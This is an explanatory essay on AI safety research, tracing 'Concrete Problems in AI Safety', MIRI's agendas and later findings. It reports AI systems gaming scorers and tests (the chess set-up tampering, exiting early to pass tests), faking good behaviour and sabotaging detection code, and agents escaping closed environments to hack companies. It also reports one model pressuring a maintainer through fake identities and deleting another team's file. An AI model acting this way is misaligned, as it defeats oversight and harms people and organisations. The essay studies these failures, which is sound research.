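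**Vingean reflection**, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is the problem of how an AI can reason about a smarter successor it designs. The AI can't predict everything the successor will do, or the successor wouldn't be smarter, so it has to trust the successor on general grounds. In formal logic, it can't justify that trust by arguing that its own reasoning is sound and the successor reasons the same way. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a consistent system of the relevant kind can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. If it could prove this for every statement, it could prove anything, including contradictions. MIRI called this problem the Löbian obstacle.

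The problems on this list don't much resemble those of the cleaning robot in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety." They aren't predictions of how AI will fail, though they are easy to mistake for them. Yudkowsky had told the others in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle might never arise in a real AI. He valued it because it was a precise question about self-reference that other people could start working on. Steinhardt had heard him explain this several times and still thought he meant it was a small obstacle that somebody would have to overcome.

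Soares and Fallenstein chose their problems by four criteria. A problem had to be tractable already. It had to be uncrowded, which is why they left out program verification. It had to help make AI safe in particular, rather than more capable. And it had to be one that people could not safely leave to later machines. An automated engineer with poor vision could still improve computer vision, but it would not be safe to ask an AI that has reasons to deceive its programmers to design one that doesn't.

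Soares and Fallenstein defended putting theory first with an example from chess. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no machine could play the game, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how an ideal player could search the tree of all possible continuations. No computer can search the whole tree, but without the idea of a full search, programmers would have no good reason to trust the shortcuts they use instead. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar theory for intelligence in general.

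Soares and Fallenstein also cited the evolved circuit that turned into a radio, but drew a different lesson from it than Amodei and colleagues would two years later. They pointed out that the radio would never have appeared in a simulation containing only the features its designers thought relevant. They concluded that even extensive testing isn't enough without a formal account of why the system should keep working in other settings. A richer test can reveal such a failure only if it includes the relevant feature, which in this case was a nearby computer whose signals the circuit picked up.

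### Two rules for choosing a problem

In July 2016, a month after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared, MIRI's blog post *New paper* compared its approach with that of agent foundations. According to the post, agent-foundations researchers aimed to start with the long-term problems that people understand least, since those probably need the most work and are most likely to change how researchers see everything else. "Concrete Problems" instead started with the long-term problems that apply most to current systems, since those are easiest to connect to existing research.

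The post also announced a further MIRI agenda, this time about machine learning, which was to take about half of the institute's research time from then on. It was meant for the case where advanced AI arrives fairly soon and grows out of existing methods. MIRI matched the topics of all three agendas, sometimes only roughly:

| "Concrete Problems" | MIRI's machine learning agenda | MIRI's 2014 agenda |
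|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Goals about the environment instead of sensory data | Realistic world-models |
| Negative side effects | Impact measures | Domesticity (giving an AI reasons to have little impact) |
| Distributional shift | Noticing when training data leave a question open | The same problem, applied to learning values |
| Scalable oversight | Informed oversight | No match |
| Safe exploration | No match | No match |

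Decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection have no counterpart on either machine learning list. But four of the five concrete problems resemble problems on a MIRI list, so the two camps disagreed less about what could go wrong than the two rules suggest.

They differed more over what would count as a solution. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, the 2016 paper that set out the new agenda, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues required a method to keep working on systems far more capable than any that existed. They considered a method unsatisfactory if it depended on the system never discovering some fact or thinking of some strategy. They had in mind guarantees such as "after a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes".

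By that standard, the speech recogniser that Amodei and colleagues hoped for would be inadequate even if it worked as intended, because an accurate estimate of its error rate would not prevent errors. Taylor and colleagues rejected an existing technique, conformal prediction, on similar grounds. It gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one about 95% of the time. That would mean about 50,000 misses in a million decisions, and they were worried about cases where even one miss is unacceptable. They did not say how to get the stronger guarantee, and they considered both of the other agendas valuable.

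### Do the lethal problems show up in time?

By 2022 the objection had become much harsher. Yudkowsky argued that people would have to get alignment right on the first try with an AI capable of killing everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from a failure. Many of the problems would not appear in weaker systems. For example, an AI has little reason to fake good behaviour until it can understand that it is being trained and what it could gain by deceiving people. Researchers could try to produce such problems early, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, produce them in the right form, and find remedies that still worked later. He also complained that the field attracted people to problems on which they could appear to succeed and publish a paper.

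Soares (2022), in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, called the expected break the "sharp left turn". At some point an AI's abilities begin to generalise to many new domains, but its good behaviour does not. His analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and for a long time what people wanted served that end well enough, but once they became capable of science they invented contraception.

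Soares discussed a series of research plans in dialogues with imaginary versions of their authors, and warned that he might be misrepresenting the real ones. He thought most of the plans assumed that the turn would not happen. He compared tools for reading an AI's internal concepts to scans of our ancestors' brains. Someone using the scans might have decoded vision and hunger quite well, but been lost once the animals began to do abstract mathematics. Soares still wanted more of this research, but thought the people doing it were aiming too low.

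Evolution is a single example, and its relevance to AI training is doubtful. One of Soares's imaginary critics objects that natural selection never tried to make people care about their number of descendants, whereas AI developers can look for bad goals during training and correct them. Soares responds by asking for specific ideas, which is a fair challenge but doesn't make the analogy stronger.

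Paul Christiano, a co-author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" who by then ran the Alignment Research Center, replied in a comment on the post that the sharp left turn was too vague to work with. His own group listed specific ways an AI's abilities might extend far beyond its training, such as longer chains of logical deduction or continued trial and error after release, and checked whether proposed safety methods would still work in those cases. He said that existing methods failed for more basic reasons, and he knew of none that handled every other failure one could describe but would still fail in a sharp left turn. He therefore preferred to work on AI built with known techniques, whose problems were the most likely to occur and resembled the more exotic ones. If that work succeeded, the resulting AI would itself try to solve whatever problems came with new techniques.

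The researcher John Wentworth answered that turning a vague worry into a concrete problem may be the hard part, in which case people who work only on concrete problems will never get to it. Christiano said that by "concrete" he didn't mean formal, only that one could give examples. His argument is stronger here, because researchers have no way to choose between two methods for addressing a danger that nobody can illustrate, even if the danger is real. But his reply doesn't answer Yudkowsky's claim about timing, because an example on paper is not a test, and some failures that people can describe clearly may be impossible to produce safely.

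### Could the theory show progress?

Theoretical work also had a feedback problem. In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at one of MIRI's funders, put the chance that a mature theory of highly reliable agents would significantly help people build safe AI at about 10%. He agreed with MIRI that the existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory, but he could find no case where anyone had used a complete theory of that kind to design or fix a real AI system. He thought that if the theory was going to apply to advanced systems, some early version of it should apply to current ones. Few machine learning researchers were enthusiastic about the work, and having AI learn to reason from human examples and feedback seemed more promising to him. He still wanted the work to continue at about its existing scale, since hardly anyone else would do it and he might be wrong.

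Soares replied that MIRI did not expect each piece of theory to prevent a particular failure. He hoped the theory would help people see what their methods are approximating, as probability theory does in machine learning. That hope is reasonable, but outsiders have little to check in the meantime.

Mathematicians can make progress without experiments. In September 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and proved that it has many desirable properties. It is far too slow to run in practice. But Yudkowsky reported in 2022 that MIRI's work on the shutdown button had failed to find a coherent description of an agent that would let people switch it off but wouldn't try to get itself switched off.

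In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, and its agent-foundations team left later that year. Yudkowsky and Soares had come to believe that neither kind of research would be ready in time, and in September 2025 they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

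### Steinhardt's second thoughts

Steinhardt moved some way towards the other side, though not because of MIRI's theorems. In early 2022, his blog series *More Is Different for AI* contrasted an "engineering" approach to safety, which starts from existing systems, with a "philosophy" approach, which starts from thought experiments about very advanced ones. He had begun mostly with the engineering approach, but now thought that most machine learning researchers badly underrated the philosophy approach.

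Steinhardt was moved by the behaviour of machine learning systems themselves. He took his title from an essay by the physicist Philip Anderson about how large quantities of something can behave differently from small ones. For example, uranium starts a chain reaction only when enough of it is packed together. Similarly, once language models were large enough, they could pick up a new task from a few examples in their instructions, although nobody had specifically trained them to do so. If systems keep changing in kind as they grow, extrapolating from current ones is unreliable, so researchers have to give thought experiments some weight. He took seriously a thought experiment about an AI that behaves well in training only because it is in training.

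He still valued experiments. He thought the philosophers underrated data, and that empirical findings often hold over surprisingly large changes in scale, provided somebody thinks hard about which findings should carry over and what might stop them.

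## What happened to the five problems, and how did they shape the field?

Reward hacking is the best test of whether small failures predict large ones, because researchers have observed it in increasingly capable systems for ten years. Amodei and colleagues expected it to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex. They wrote that designers could often correct it without much harm in the simpler systems of 2016.

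### From a boat race to a cyber-attack

In December 2016 Amodei and Jack Clark described an agent that OpenAI had trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players are supposed to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished, yet on average it scored about 20% more than human players.

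The agent found the lagoon by trial and error. A language model can also read the instructions and work out how somebody will score the result. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, reports that developers now train language models on rewards from models of people's preferences and from automatic checkers, such as tests a program must pass. It argues that reward hacking is no longer just a collection of local bugs, because language models can reason about how they are evaluated.

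Palisade Research, a non-profit, told language models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they could not beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 won no normal games but tampered with the set-up in 88% of its runs. The older o1-preview tried to tamper with it in 36% of 123 runs. These results fit the 2016 prediction, but two models are a small sample, and "win" is an odd instruction when the only way to win is to cheat. The models' training was also over, so they got no reward for winning. Researchers now call this behavior reward hacking too, assuming that it comes from training.

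In July 2026, OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking an outside company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had found a way to exchange messages, and that 700 of them went on to join the attack. The attack grew out of the agents' joint efforts to fool the automated scorer of a cybersecurity benchmark. They were apparently more interested in how the scorer worked than in stealing the answers. This is a single incident, and part of the evidence about motive is the agents' own written reasoning. But as in the boat race, the agents were trying to score without doing the task as intended, this time with serious consequences.

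### Does cheating on small tasks lead to worse?

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They told a language model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in real coding environments where the cheats worked. One cheat was to make the program exit with a success code before any test could fail. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to fake good behaviour and to cooperate with malicious users, which nobody had trained it to do. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs.

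When the training instructions permitted cheating, the model still cheated, but its other bad behaviour mostly disappeared. So the spread from cheating to other bad behaviour seems to depend on how the model interprets cheating, and doesn't follow automatically from being rewarded for it.

Other researchers repeated the experiment on four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Most learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour was weaker and inconsistent. In one of the two set-ups, the largest model showed hardly any wider misbehaviour, but it had already been through its developer's own training, so size may not be the reason. The experiments show that a small failure can grow into a worse one, but not how often this happens in ordinary training or whether it becomes more likely as models improve.

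*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how cheating spreads among agents that can see one another's work. Its 17 preregistered experiments used six leading models and 20,111 agents. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before any teammate had submitted anything. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Agents then got a new problem and an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record.

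That 38-point difference is good evidence that exposure to one cheat causes others. But some agents may have taken the statement about visible tests as permission, and gaming a second test is no worse than gaming the first.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, compares current models. It gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which they cheat. The company keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, and gives the worst model's cheating rate.

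| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models available, so cheating does not simply rise with capability. Developers can evidently do a lot to reduce it. This is encouraging for anyone who hoped work on present systems would produce remedies, but we can't tell from it whether the remedies will last. A model may cheat rarely in these 25 scenarios because it has learned not to tamper with scorers, or because it has learned which kinds of cheating get caught.

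Cawley (2026) quotes the view in the article's title, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The tracker measures only cheating on low-stakes tasks, so it gives no direct evidence for that view. Some cheating may also go undetected. Researchers at AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, used a language model to search for cheating in cybersecurity tests, and they treat their rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise presents its figures on benchmark cheating as what its tool detected, and makes no absolute claim about how any model behaves. Harm could also change even if the rate of cheating stayed constant. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that more capable models could find cheats that are harder to detect and do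 more damage.

### How human preferences became a training method

Of the five problems, scalable oversight led to the most widely used method. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike, Amodei and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots without access to the reward function. People watched pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and chose the one they preferred. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, a program that predicts how much people will like a behaviour, and the agent learned to get a high score from it.

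The reward model gives each moment of a clip a number and adds the numbers up. If the two clips have totals A and B, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

e^A / (e^A + e^B).

*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for such methods, identifies this as the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores. If A is 2 and B is 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that the person will choose the first clip. If they do, the training error is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If they choose the second, the error is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, and training pushes the two totals closer together or reverses them. Totals of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, because the prediction depends only on the difference between them, so the model can learn from comparisons which of two clips is better but not whether either is good.

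People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it complex new behaviours, such as a backflip. The clips they judged lasted one or two seconds, according to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), and the system saved effort by requesting feedback on the clips where several reward models disagreed most. This closely follows the 2016 proposal for an agent that sees its reward only occasionally and chooses when to request it.

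The method was prone to reward hacking from the start. OpenAI reported in 2017 that a simulated robot meant to grasp an object had instead put its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the people judging the clips. Amodei and colleagues had warned that quick checks would make reward hacking worse, and this robot was checked by people watching a screen.

OpenAI then applied the method to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to follow instructions over answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. ChatGPT followed that November, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) became a standard part of chatbot training. Many developers now supplement it with judgements from other AI models.

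That comparison with GPT-3 is also central to a dispute over whether this was safety research at all. If feedback can improve a product more than a hundredfold increase in size, it helps companies sell AI and raise money to build more of it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made roughly this case against RLHF in 2023. Christiano replied that researchers needed a basic method in place before they could study harder alignment problems, and that holding it back would have delayed commercial progress only for a while, after which it would have caught up more abruptly. Amodei and colleagues had predicted that better oversight would help reinforcement learning "independent of its relevance to safety".

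Both sides can be right about the facts, since a model that does what people ask is safer in some ways and also sells better. They disagree about how soon others would have built something like ChatGPT anyway, which nobody can test.

### Side effects, safe exploration and distributional shift

Researchers built several test worlds for side effects. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes a task in *AI Safety Gridworlds* that requires an agent to reach its destination without changing its surroundings irreversibly. SafeLife (2019) used larger worlds with moving patterns that an agent could easily disrupt, and researchers had some success there with penalties on impact. But no leading developer is known to train its agents with such a penalty. Developers rely mostly on human feedback, explicit instructions and limits on what an agent can access. Side effects still occur. In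 one of Gray Swan's tests, an agent meant to free up storage deleted a file another team was using. Gray Swan counts this as reward hacking, but it is a side effect in the 2016 sense, like the broken vase in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 unverified user reports of misbehaving agents, and a language model classified 622 of them as involving destructive actions.

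In 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of environments for safe exploration, with Amodei again among the authors. Simulated robots had to reach goals while keeping their contact with hazards below a limit, and accidents during training counted. The problem then seemed to matter less, because a chatbot can try out bad answers in training without hurting anyone. It mattered again once developers trained agents to use computers. Developers usually train these agents in a closed environment, where mistakes should do no harm. This is a form of bounded exploration, and it works only if the environment really is closed. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies.

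The WILDS benchmark (2020) collected real cases of distributional shift, such as medical images from new hospitals. Models did much worse on the new data, and methods designed to handle the shift did not close the gap. Other researchers found that importance weighting had less and less effect on large neural networks as training went on. Training on huge and varied collections of data helped most, a cruder version of the 2016 paper's suggestion to train on many distributions. Progress has been less steady on getting models to assign low confidence to their wrong answers. OpenAI found that GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy well on exam questions before the final stage of training, which included human feedback, and much less well afterwards.

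### What the paper influenced

The paper's influence is easiest to document where later researchers cite it or organise their work around it. Leike and colleagues listed it, along with both of MIRI's agendas, among recent attempts to turn safety concerns into technical problems. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* calls it a "landmark paper" and discusses the five problems one by one. The 2017 work on human preferences cites it and shares two authors with it, but both papers drew on an earlier informal essay by Christiano, so the essay accounts for some of that influence.

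In 2021 Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt published a successor list, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which groups problems under robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Robustness covers distributional shift and deliberate attacks, which the 2016 paper had left to others. Monitoring covers honest outputs and hidden behaviour planted in a model. Systemic safety includes using machine learning to defend computer networks and to help institutions make better decisions. Schulman and Steinhardt had also helped write the 2016 list, but by 2021 they had decided that accidents were too narrow a subject.

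The Singapore Consensus on research priorities, from an international conference in 2025, divides the field into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them once they are in use. It still includes scalable oversight and robustness, but side effects and safe exploration are no longer main categories. The overlap is weak evidence that *Concrete Problems* influenced the field, since engineers worried about robustness long before 2016. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review that cites *Concrete Problems*, found a lot of safety research on the practical problems of current systems, though much of it would probably exist without any list of problems.

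The six authors also influenced the field through their jobs. Amodei and Olah helped found Anthropic in 2021, where Amodei is chief executive and Olah leads research into the inner workings of models. Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, played a leading part in creating ChatGPT before moving to Anthropic and then Thinking Machines Lab. Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley and co-founded Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for understanding AI systems. Mané started SourceCred, a project that rewards contributors to open-source software. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI and later AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and now heads the Alignment Research Center. He also recently joined OpenAI's board (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). These careers put the paper's ideas close to the people building the most capable systems, but the authors might well have had the same careers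 without writing the paper.

### Were the accidents really technical?

Raji and Dobbe compared three of the five problems with real failures and concluded that the list puts the causes in the wrong place. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators gave the official cause as an "inadequate safety culture", though the crash looks like a failure of safe exploration, since the company was collecting data on public roads and the software did not identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. The operator was looking at a phone, and Uber's managers could check on operators after the fact but rarely did.

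Raji and Dobbe illustrate the oversight problem with IBM's Watson, on which a cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years. Privacy laws prevented the system from using patient records, so it relied on medical guidelines and journal articles. When a new drug changed the treatment of some lung cancers on evidence from very few patients, Watson's advice did not change. Raji and Dobbe suggest that machine learning is unsuitable for some uses, a possibility people are unlikely to consider if they ask only how to supervise the system better. They also count harms that come from building a system, such as underpaid people labelling disturbing images, which no penalty on an agent's actions would prevent.

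"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" can fairly be defended against this criticism. It set fairness, privacy and policy aside as related subjects but called work on them urgent, and it said that methods for avoiding side effects would not replace extensive testing. The Uber car also failed to recognise a pedestrian, and better software would have left less for the operator to catch. But Uber neglected a safety mechanism it already had, and a developer could do the same with any method on the paper's list. A developer that wrongly believes its test environment is closed has made an organisational mistake as well as a technical one.

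### What the list did not foresee well

Unlike the cleaning robot, which works alone and does not know what its designers wanted, present-day agents work in groups and can often state the rule they are breaking. Vaid found that one agent's cheat can spread to the rest of the group. The Decoder describes one model that raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out anyway. More data about what people want would not obviously help with such a model.

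Models have also become better at recognising tests. Amodei and colleagues treated this as a weakness of one remedy, the trip wire, but it affects nearly every experiment they proposed, because an unsafe model can pass by behaving well when it detects a test. Ordinary audits have failed as well. After one of its models attacked a real software project during a UK government test, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not warned of misalignment that severe.

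### Christiano's warning

Christiano used that incident in a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026. The model had posted malicious code and then, when a human maintainer stood in the way, used fake identities to pressure them. *Sock puppets* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton explained the behavior by saying that training rewards a system for a high score, which is different from teaching it to help people, and that systems are learning to game the grading. They called RLHF, which Christiano had helped invent, a "temporary band-aid, not a cure".

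He opened by saying that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, in which AI systems would be in charge and people could no longer stop them. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, according to Wells (2026) in *Driverless*. The figure is his own judgement, not a result of experiments on reward hacking. In an interview with Patel a few days later, Christiano said he expected fixes for reward hacking and better graders to help for the next few generations of models. Beyond that, he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.
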